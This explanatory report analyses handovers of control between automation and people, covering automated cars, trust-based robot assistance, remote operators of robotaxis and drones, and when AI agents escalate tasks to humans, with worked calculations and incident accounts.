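When many automated cars reach the same roadworks, their drivers may all take over in the same place, while each is still driving badly. Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021), in *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, describe how TransAID, a research project funded by the European Union, tackled this by radio from the roadside. It developed three kinds of measure:

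- Preventing handbacks: the road operator sends the car a path round the blocked lane, or speed and lane advice that creates gaps at a junction, so the car can keep driving itself.
- Distributing handbacks: the operator suggests a different place or time for each car.
- Managing handbacks: the operator tells the car where it could stop safely if its driver does not respond.

An earlier scheme broadcast one warning to every car, and each car issued its takeover request at the same distance from the roadworks. This gave drivers more time, but neighbouring cars still handed back control together. When each car gets its own message, the first driver can recover before the second takes over.

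Coll-Perales and colleagues cite a study in which drivers' steering settled about 10 seconds after handbacks that came at regular intervals, but took 35 to 40 seconds to settle when the intervals varied. A car at 80 km/h travels 780 to 890 metres in that longer time, so two cars travelling side by side might have to hand back control most of a kilometre apart. Spacing out handbacks this way on a busy motorway would need a long stretch of road.

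In the cited simulations, spreading out handbacks raised the number of vehicles getting through by 20 per cent and the average speed by 120 per cent. It also cut the probability of a time to collision below 3 seconds by 88 per cent. Traffic must have been very slow for its average speed to more than double, so the gain would presumably be smaller on a quieter road. The results also depend on the simulations' assumptions about how badly people drive after a takeover.

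Coll-Perales and colleagues then built a roadside unit and an automated car and tested the messages in field trials. The scheme kept cars from handing back control close together and helped them find safe places to stop much better than the broadcast warning did. The messages therefore work, but a trial with prototypes can't show how ordinary drivers would respond or what happens when most surrounding cars have no radio.

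Roadside help works best for problems that stay in one place. It can do little about a crash that happened seconds ago unless the operator has already detected it. A car must also receive the location of a safe stopping place while it can still reach it, so the TransAID scheme sends updated locations as the car moves, although most drivers will take over and not need one.

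## What changes when an estimate of trust triggers the handback?

Most handbacks begin because the automation has reached a limit or soon will. In trust-triggered switching, a handback begins because a model estimates that the person's trust has fallen too low, even if the automation could carry on. The reasoning is that a distrustful person is likely to interrupt anyway, and an orderly request to take over is better than a sudden grab for the controls.

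Nobody can observe trust directly, so the model has to infer it. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) reviews ten earlier estimators of trust or workload. One, by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), used drivers' eye movements, how long they left the automation on and how well they did another task. Others use interventions or ratings. *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) also considers people's self-confidence, which matters because a person who distrusts a robot may trust their own driving even less.

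### A robot that requests help when trust is low

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built and tested a complete scheme. A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through a camera. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the person to steer the arm with a joystick. The person can also interrupt an attempt. An object is easy if the arm has a clear path to it and hard if something is in the way. The robot succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones.

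The model treats trust as either high or low and keeps a running probability that it is high. Its estimates of how people behave come from 33 students, who each watched 71 attempts or requests. The table gives the estimates for hard objects.

| | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot try | 94% | 43% |
| Trust is high after the robot succeeds | 100% | 64% |
| Trust is high after it fails or the person interrupts | 67% | 12% |
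| Trust is high after it requests help | 100% | 13% |

The robot never requests help with easy objects. It requests help with a hard one if the probability that trust is high is about 0.73 or less. Suppose the probability starts at 0.82, the researchers' estimate for a new participant, and the robot then drops a hard object. The probability becomes

0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.57

so the robot requests help with the next hard object. Each request raises the probability only slightly, to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and then 0.75. One failure therefore leads to four handbacks, even if nothing else goes wrong. Succeeding with easy objects doesn't shorten the series, because in this model it does nothing to repair trust.

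The length of the series depends on the 13 per cent in the last row, which has a standard error of 17 percentage points. If that estimate had been zero, the robot would have requested help with every hard object from then on. It could not have regained trust after that, because doing so required a successful attempt at a hard object.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never requested help. The median score was 84 points with the trust-based robot and 69 with the other. Requesting help sometimes was better than never requesting it, but the experiment doesn't show how much the trust estimate contributed, because it included no robot that requested help on a simpler basis.

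### What the score leaves out

The robot chooses its actions to maximise a score. A successful attempt earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, an interrupted one earns nothing, and a request for help earns 1. The request earns that point whether the person was ready or had to work out what the arm was doing, because the score includes no penalty for the transition itself.

The threshold of 0.73 follows almost directly from these points. If the person doesn't interrupt, an attempt at a hard object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Let b be the probability that trust is high. Looking only one object ahead, an attempt and a request are worth the same when

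1.25 × (0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)) = 1

which gives b ≈ 0.73. Now suppose that every change of control costs a quarter of a point, whether the robot requested it or the person interrupted. By the same calculation, the threshold falls to 0.46. At about 1.1 points per change, the robot should never request help at all. A modest transition cost can therefore change the policy completely.

Leaving out a penalty for interrupting people does little harm in this task, because a robot at a shelf can wait. In Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, people supervised a similar robot while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. They could finish with the ball before helping, since the robot had stopped. The score also included their tracking performance, so it indirectly penalized interruptions. A car at 120 km/h can't wait, and a system that scored its handbacks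 the same way would request far too many.

### Does the trigger fire at the wrong moments?

Trust falls when the automation performs badly, which happens in difficult situations. With equal numbers of easy and hard objects, about nine in ten of the robot's failures would involve hard ones. The policy then requests help only with hard objects, so every handback comes when the task is most difficult. Similarly, if a car brakes needlessly twice in heavy rain, the estimate of trust might fall, and the driver would get control while it is still raining heavily.

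A person's help is worth most when the trust estimate triggers a handback, provided the person does better in that situation than the automation. Someone with a joystick and plenty of time probably does, but a driver who has just looked up may not, at least for the first half-minute.

Low trust may also be a sign that the person is struggling. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people who steered a robot along a path trusted it less when they tracked the path less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). A handback triggered by low trust would then give more control to the people who were handling it worst. The correlation is weaker evidence because it seems to pool two measurements from each of 24 people, taken at different levels of autonomy. People trusted the robot more at the higher level, and if they also tracked better there, the robot's extra help could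 explain both.

The estimate can also be wrong about why a person took control. Mangalindan and colleagues' model treats an interruption as a sign of low trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) uses the opposite assumption, that people step in more often with robots they trust, because in its task they take over to plan a faster but riskier route. The Porsche commuters intervened mostly out of preference. In *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023), Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq found that drivers in virtual reality gave control to the car in 82 per cent of drives when they had another task and 68 per cent when they had none. A driver who takes the wheel after finishing an email may therefore trust the car as much as before.

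### Are distrustful people readier?

The best argument for using trust as the trigger is that people who distrust a machine watch it more closely, so they should take over better. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction matters*, tested this with 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Before a 17-minute motorway drive, some read information that encouraged trust and others read information that discouraged it. Those encouraged to trust the car looked at the road less. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, they took about 1.15 seconds longer on average, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

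This is good evidence that distrustful drivers cope better with a given handback, but not that low trust is a good reason to start one, because every driver faced the same critical situation however much they trusted the car. The distrust also came from what they had read beforehand, whereas in a trust-triggered scheme it usually comes from something that has just gone wrong.

That second kind of distrust seems to help less. In Chen and Liu's study, a miss lowered trust but slowed the next takeover, and DEKRA's warier passengers still failed to take over safely and in time. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that people with low trust supervise the robot more closely, but they infer this from poorer scores on the moving-ball task. Their model is based on 11 people, and they didn't record where anyone looked.

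Even if distrustful people are readier to take over, low trust is a poor trigger for a handback. It gives practice and control to people who were already watching, while the most trusting people get neither until the automation reaches a real limit. In Körber's study, these were the drivers who hit the obstacle. An estimate of trust would be more useful for deciding how early to issue a necessary takeover request. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that drivers who trust a car more than its reliability justifies may need a longer time budget.

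The simulator study of 20 drivers did not test handbacks triggered by an estimate of trust. The drivers could switch the car's automation on and off as they liked, and it never failed. The study's method does work out separately for each driver whether trust, perceived risk or workload influences their use of automation. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so their robot would treat a habitually cautious supervisor the same as one who had just stopped trusting it.

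### How long must the person keep control?

Invented figures can illustrate the loss from a handback. Suppose errors, delays and discomfort are combined into a single loss, which grows by 1.0 unit a second while the automation handles a difficult stretch. After a handback, the loss grows by 2.0 units a second for the first 20 seconds, then by 0.4 units a second once the person has settled into the task.

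| Time since the handback | Loss if the automation continues | Loss if the person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 20 | 40 |
| 30 s | 30 | 44 |
| 53 s | 53 | 53 |
| 120 s | 120 | 80 |

The switch pays only if the person keeps control for more than about 53 seconds. If the automation takes control back after 30 seconds, the handback has cost 14 units more than leaving it alone, although the person is the better driver. In general,

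break-even time = r × (n − s) / (a − s)

where r is how long the person takes to settle, n is the person's loss per second until then, s is the loss per second once settled, and a is the automation's. The top of the fraction, r × (n − s), is 32 units here. It is the charge that the robot's score leaves out, and the person earns it back at 0.6 units a second. If the settled person is no better than the automation, the handback never pays.

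The next table shows how the break-even time depends on the assumptions.

| Situation | r | n | s | a | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 s | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 53 s |
| Person was already watching closely | 8 s | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 11 s |
| Person settles slowly | 40 s | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 107 s |
| Harder scene, all losses double | 20 s | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 53 s |
| Harder scene, early losses triple | 20 s | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 87 s |

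The second row supports the trigger and the last row counts against it. A harder scene lengthens the break-even time if it worsens an unsettled person's performance more than the automation's. If it affects the automation and the person equally, settled or not, the break-even time stays the same, but the loss from switching back too soon doubles. A settling time of forty seconds is plausible, given the steering results that Coll-Perales and colleagues cite.

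The calculation applies only while the automation can still cope. When the automation reaches a real limit, continuing may cause a crash, so a handback or a safe stop is necessary however long the person takes to settle into control.

### Rules for a trust trigger

The break-even time depends mostly on how ready the person is, so a scheme needs a separate readiness condition. Low trust can be a reason to consider a handback, but whether it goes ahead should depend on the person's hands, eyes and workload. The multi-robot scheme partly does this by letting a person take over the planning only if they are not overloaded. Halin and colleagues leave trust out of their driving framework.

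The scheme also needs a minimum period of control for the person. In the example, the software shouldn't start a handback if the difficult stretch will last less than 53 seconds, about 1.2 kilometres at 80 km/h. Once it has handed over control, it shouldn't take it back within that time just because the estimate of trust has recovered, but the person should still be free to return it early. People may choose to keep control for longer, since *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators were slower to go back to a robot's autonomy than to leave it.

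Early notice lets the person start settling while the automation is still in control. If 10 of the 20 seconds happen before the handback, the break-even time halves to 27 seconds. The return to automation also needs an announcement. In the multi-robot simulation, robots went back to autonomous mode without one, which can cause mode confusion. Shifting control gradually may also help. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) reports that, in a test with 20 people, workload was 14.3 per cent lower with a trust-based scheme that varied the degree of automation than with abrupt switching. That scheme also estimated trust in both directions, so the gradual shift may not explain the whole reduction.

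A takeover request should state a reason that concerns the task, since a message that the driver's trust seems low contains no information about the road. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found that reporting beforehand how well a robot was likely to do in an online navigation task brought people's trust closer to its real ability and improved results. The report gave people grounds to trust the robot more or less, which may remove the need for a trigger. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), by Akash and colleagues, likewise varies how much information the automation shows instead of who is in control, so no transition is needed.

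Finally, the person should be able to refuse the request, which is safe because the automation can still cope. The person may also know why the estimate is wrong, for example that he switched the system off earlier only so he could overtake. A refusal is evidence about trust, so the model should use it to correct the estimate before triggering another request.

### Planned returns to manual control

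A handback can also be worthwhile when neither trust nor the automation's performance has declined. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while monitoring automation that handled engine faults. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for everyone else.

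All the groups missed most of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then controlled the task manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the task was automated again. This improvement fits Bainbridge's argument that people keep their knowledge of a process by using it.

In the loss calculation, a planned return of control on a quiet road would usually seem wasteful, because the automation is doing well. The benefit comes later, when the person notices a failure they would otherwise have missed. The experiment measured how well people noticed failures, not how well they controlled anything after a takeover. Checking engine gauges is also very different from steering, so the 10 minutes can't serve as a recommended duration for drivers.

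People got control back at a planned moment or after monitoring poorly, which is more likely in those who trust the automation too much. This timing and choice of people were nearly the reverse of what a trust trigger would produce. A car that followed this example would ask its most relaxed owners to drive for ten minutes on a clear, dry motorway. These owners would be the least likely to see why, so the request would need a good explanation.

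## Can a remote operator take over a driverless vehicle or a field robot?

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, nobody is at the wheel to take over, so the company has to help it in some other way. In remote assistance, a person in an operations centre advises the vehicle, which keeps control. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes over a wireless link. In on-site recovery, somebody goes to the vehicle and drives or tows it away. American companies rely mainly on remote assistance, and most say their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely.

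Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. An Aurora lorry might send a query about an unusual road closure, and it follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional's robotaxis propose a plan, which a remote agent approves or replaces. The agent might, for instance, substitute two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, Motional can send somebody to the vehicle.

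### What the remote person lacks

A driver who looks up from a book knows roughly which road the car is on and how heavy the traffic has been, but a remote agent usually knows neither. Waymo's software connects an agent to a vehicle only when the vehicle requests advice, and seconds later the agent returns to a pool to await a request from another vehicle. The agent cannot know whether the lorry ahead stopped ten seconds or ten minutes ago unless the display is designed to show it.

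A driver can feel braking, a slippery surface or a kerb under the wheel, but a remote operator has to infer them from a screen. The cameras and monitors also limit how wide a view the operator has, and the pictures arrive late because they have to cross a network.

Companies make up for this mainly by keeping the task small. The vehicle typically stops or slows down and sends the agent a single question, so the agent needs only enough situation awareness to answer it. Stopping also removes the time budget in the usual sense, because the vehicle is no longer approaching a limit. But the wait can cause serious problems for other people, such as an ambulance crew stuck behind the vehicle.

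A remote agent can help once the immediate danger has passed. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had already braked by itself, which an agent with no prior awareness of the situation could not have done in time.

### Who may move the vehicle?

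In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The table combines their replies with the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office. The delays are one-way travel times for information between vehicle and agent.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Delay reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | none given |
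| May Mobility | advise | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | advise | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | advise, reposition and drive | Texas, California | none given |
| Waymo | advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep forward | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
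| Zoox | advise | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's operators may drive a car directly only as a last resort. Tesla's letter says that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). The software also checks the connection and the state of the car before accepting commands. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

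Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What a delay costs in metres

During a 250-millisecond delay, a car travels 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 3.4 metres at 30 mph.

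A remote driver faces two delays, because the picture takes time to arrive and the command takes time to return. The next table assumes 250 milliseconds each way, and its last column adds an illustrative 1 second for the driver to react.

| Speed | One-way delay (0.25 s) | Both ways (0.5 s) | Both ways plus reaction (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
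| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 6.7 m | 20.1 m |

A person sitting in the car at 30 mph would also travel 13.4 metres while reacting, so the link makes the distance before braking 50% longer. Tesla's speed cap reduces the problem, but at 10 mph the link still adds 2.2 metres, which could matter if a pedestrian steps out just in front of the car.

Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that study, 28 people drove in a simulator, and their driving was already worse at about 300 milliseconds. The round-trip delay would reach that figure for Waymo's American centres and exceed it for its Philippine centres, which is a good reason for Waymo not to drive its cars remotely. Tesla's delay matters most because it is the only one of the seven companies that drives its cars remotely, but it gave no figure.

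The case against slow links is weaker when the remote agent only advises the vehicle. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a delay that makes remote assistance dangerous. Waymo reports that a car gets its answer "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, and most of that time must be the agent looking and deciding. The extra tenth of a second when the agent is in the Philippines adds little. Advice can still go out of date while the agent is thinking, so safety depends heavily on whether the vehicle checks the advice before acting on it.

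### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. But the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 that shows a gap in this safeguard.

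An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

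The car could reject a path because its own sensors showed a cyclist there. It had no similar way to reject this answer, because it had requested help with a question it could not resolve confidently. The safeguard protects against advice that conflicts with what the vehicle has detected, but it is much weaker when the advice determines how the vehicle interprets the scene.

Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information over a slow link. The first seems unlikely, because Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence and the ones with Philippine licences work abroad. The slow link is also unconvincing, because the bus was stationary with its lights flashing, and a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown the same thing. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean that the vehicle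 was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB has not determined a cause.

Remote assistance also fails when the vehicle doesn't request it. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026 after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no trigger to request help, so this is another silent failure. The remote agent is in a worse position to catch it than a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road.

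### The senator's criticism and the companies' defence

The most important complaint from Markey's office is that every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles need help. The office argues that cars which depend heavily on people are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should be able to judge. It also objects to Waymo's use of agents abroad, which is unique among the seven companies. These agents make up about half of Waymo's remote workforce and need only a local driving licence.

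Waymo answers that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of how well its cars drive, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. The rate per mile has also fallen, although the company regards the figures as trade secrets. Its overseas agents learn American road rules, and only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

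The companies are right that a request for remote help is not a failure. A car that requests a second opinion and proceeds safely without waiting for it may be more careful than one that never does. But if cars handle the easy cases themselves, the agents' answers matter mainly in the hard ones, so errors matter more than the small number of answers would suggest. Waymo measures whether its agents answer correctly but hasn't published the results, and an audit of training and procedures is a poor substitute for them.

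Motional has given one of the few figures on what prompts these requests. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This is evidence that its software has become better at passing obstacles, but it does not show that its cars request help less often, because the total number of requests could have risen while the share involving obstacles fell.

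### How many vehicles can one operator handle?

The missing frequency matters for safety because it determines how many people a fleet needs. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs help. If each vehicle runs for 40 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, the fan-out, or number of vehicles one operator can handle, is 40/1 + 1 = 41. The operator deals with one vehicle while the other 40 are running.

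Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, which is close to the example's figure. This doesn't show that the example's times are right, because some vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment, and some agents are doing other work, such as checking whether a car is clean.

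A fan-out of 41 is also an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no spare time. If two vehicles need help in the same minute, one has to wait, and the operator catches up only if later requests happen to be fewer or shorter than usual. With 20 vehicles, the operator would be busy about half the time and could catch up after small clusters of requests.

Interaction time includes the remote version of takeover time, because the agent has to understand the scene before answering. If that takes 30 seconds longer than planned, fan-out falls from 41 to under 28. The next table shows this and several other cases, along with the number of vehicles that 70 operators could cover.

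| Neglect time | Interaction time | Vehicles per operator | Vehicles for 70 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 1 min | 41 | 2,870 |
| 40 min | 1.5 min | 27.7 | about 1,940 |
| 10 min | 1 min | 11 | 770 |
| 4 min | 1 min | 5 | 350 |
| 4 min | 3 min | 2.3 | about 160 |

The last two rows show what an emergency might look like. The formula assumes that each vehicle needs help independently of the others, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

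### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The cars had little trouble early in the blackout, but requests built up as it lasted into the evening, a Waymo manager told a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco.

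More than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes the data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which may include more than one stop by the same car. If 1,500 cars had requested help at the same moment and 70 agents had spent one minute on each, the average wait would have been about 10 minutes and the longest about 21. The requests came over several hours, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of operators to vehicles, so this calculation only indicates how quickly a queue can grow.

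Once cars are blocking a street, each request also takes longer to resolve. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out on the Stanford CIS website that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. An agent who receives requests one at a time from a pool can't easily work out that order.

The backlog extended to Waymo's hotline for first responders. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers waited 53 minutes on the line, and dispatchers called it 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA records that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

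SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that staff had to retrieve on site. Waymo counted 62 retrieved by its roadside teams or tow trucks. In two cases, first responders moved a car themselves. On-site recovery also has a low fan-out, because a crew has to drive through the same jammed streets to reach each vehicle.

City supervisors asked whether agents in the Philippines had made matters worse. Waymo answered that their location made no difference, which is plausible because an extra tenth of a second of delay is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. The problem was poor planning. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

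Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This lengthens neglect time in the formula, which helps far more than adding a few agents. It also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added out of caution, so more now depends on the cars' own decisions at dark junctions. Waymo has said that it also improved its staffing for major incidents, but not how many people it added.

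California now requires driverless-car companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, as Automotive Fleet reports. The rule took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The limit applies to answering the call, which is easier than moving the car. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power, so no remote operator could drive them and they had to be towed, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports.

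### Field robots and drones

People who operate robots in collapsed buildings have had to drive remotely for much longer, with even less information. In a 2004 study by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, operators in a 16-hour search-and-rescue drill spent significantly more time finding out about the state of the robot and its surroundings than navigating. They also had trouble fitting the robot's view into their picture of the site, and compensated by talking to teammates there. A robotaxi agent has no teammate at the scene, unless a passenger or police officer is on the line.

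The study covered one kind of robot, and cameras have improved since. But operators struggled less with picture quality than with working out which part of the surroundings they were seeing, so a sharper image may help less than a map showing the robot's position and recent path.

A ground robot can usually wait for help, like the shelf robot in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment, but in a search the wait may use up time that a trapped person does not have.

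Drones are harder to leave waiting because a hovering drone uses up its battery and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell added three kinds of delay to the fan-out calculation for one person controlling several drones: the time the operator takes to turn to a new vehicle and understand it, the time vehicles spend queuing, and the time before an operator who has lost track of a vehicle notices that it needs help. In their simulation, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce the 41 vehicles in the example to about 14.

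Lost situation awareness caused most of the reduction. It lowered capacity by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions. The simulation used identical, independent drones, so the percentages may not hold for a real mission, where the vehicles differ and bad weather affects all of them. Still, the result suggests that more automation alone won't let one person run a large fleet.

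Robotaxis avoid part of this problem by alerting their operators. Drones can also send alerts about a low battery or a lost link, but a drone searching for a missing walker may fly over him without detecting him. The operator therefore has to watch the video, and better navigation doesn't reduce the time that takes.

Mission planning can also spread out the requests. Suppose one operator launches ten drones together, and each needs 1 minute of attention to land. Their batteries run low at the same time, so the tenth waits 9 minutes. With 30-minute batteries, every drone would need to keep nearly a third of its flight time in reserve, because nobody knows which will be last. If the operator launches them a minute apart, each can land as its turn comes. San Francisco's robotaxis had no such schedule for a power cut, but a company could decide in advance which cars should pull over first and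 which questions its agents should answer last.

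## How should an AI agent or chatbot pass a task to a person partway through?

An AI agent that gets stuck can usually wait. A program that edits code or fills in web forms loses little by stopping for ten minutes, whereas a car at 120 km/h covers 20 kilometres in that time. Escalation, which means passing a task or conversation to a person before it is finished, seldom has a time limit as strict as a driver's. But the person has to understand a long stretch of work they did not do. A driver can see much of what matters by looking up at the road, while someone who returns to an agent after two hours may find thirty changed files, several abandoned attempts and a question about the last attempt.

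People seldom take over the whole task. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 588 tasks for which participants recalled the most serious difficulty and how they got past it. Human intervention moved 76.0 per cent of the tasks forward, and agents recovered alone in 23.0 per cent. A person took over the work in only 0.7 per cent, or about four tasks. More often, people added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2 per cent), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7 per cent). The figures depend on memory, but the gap is too wide for forgetfulness to explain. Most escalations therefore resemble remote assistance to a robotaxi.

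### When is it worth asking?

An agent should ask a person when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

Suppose an error takes the person 60 minutes to repair and a question takes 4 minutes to deal with. Asking saves time on average if the chance of error is above 4/60, or 6.7 per cent. The person might spend 2.5 of the 4 minutes understanding what the agent has done, half a minute answering, and 1 minute getting back into their previous work. A good summary could cut the time spent understanding to half a minute. The question would then take 2 minutes and the threshold would fall to 3.3 per cent, so the agent could raise doubts that would previously have wasted the person's time.

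The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If deleting the wrong folder would destroy 40 hours of work, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.17 per cent, which in practice means nearly always. This need not produce many questions, because irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through the company's public interface are irreversible, although Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions.

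All of this assumes that the person catches the error when asked. If he catches only a share h of errors, the rule becomes

threshold = cost of asking / (h × cost of error)

If the person catches half of the errors (h = 0.5), the 4-minute question is worth asking only when the chance of an error is above 13.3 per cent. A short summary that halves both the time the question takes and the share of errors the person catches leaves this threshold unchanged. A high threshold means that asking gives little protection, not that the agent can safely carry on, so the designer needs another safeguard, such as a backup or a block on the action.

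The agent must also estimate its own chance of error. If it is wrong but confident, it will not ask a person for help, which is another kind of silent failure.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem under the name "learning to defer". A classifier, such as one that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, learns which cases to label itself and which to pass to a person. Its training data contain the right answer for each case and usually the person's answer too, so it can learn which kinds of case it gets wrong and which the person gets wrong. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of one kind of image and a radiologist on 95 per cent, deferring those images raises accuracy on them by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the cost of the radiologist's time.

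Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* why this method is hard to transfer to agents. In classification, researchers can tell from the data when deferring would have been right, but nobody has labelled the right moment to interrupt a long task. Their system is a research prototype from Microsoft in which agents browse the web, run code and edit files. It relies on a written instruction that allows an agent to interrupt the user only for clarification or help, and only after other agents have failed. The researchers settled on that wording by using the system informally.

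The usual form of learning to defer also assumes that the handover doesn't affect the radiologist's accuracy. But a person who takes over an agent's half-finished work can be accurate only if they can reconstruct it, which depends on what the agent passes on and how long they have been away. An agent's steps, unlike separate X-rays, also build on one another, so a mistake in the second may carry into the third. Calling in a person only after every other agent has failed reduces interruptions, but that person then has to deal with the failed attempts as well.

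### How often do agents stop, and how often do people step in?

Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1 per cent lasted over 45 minutes. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

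| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To obtain passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
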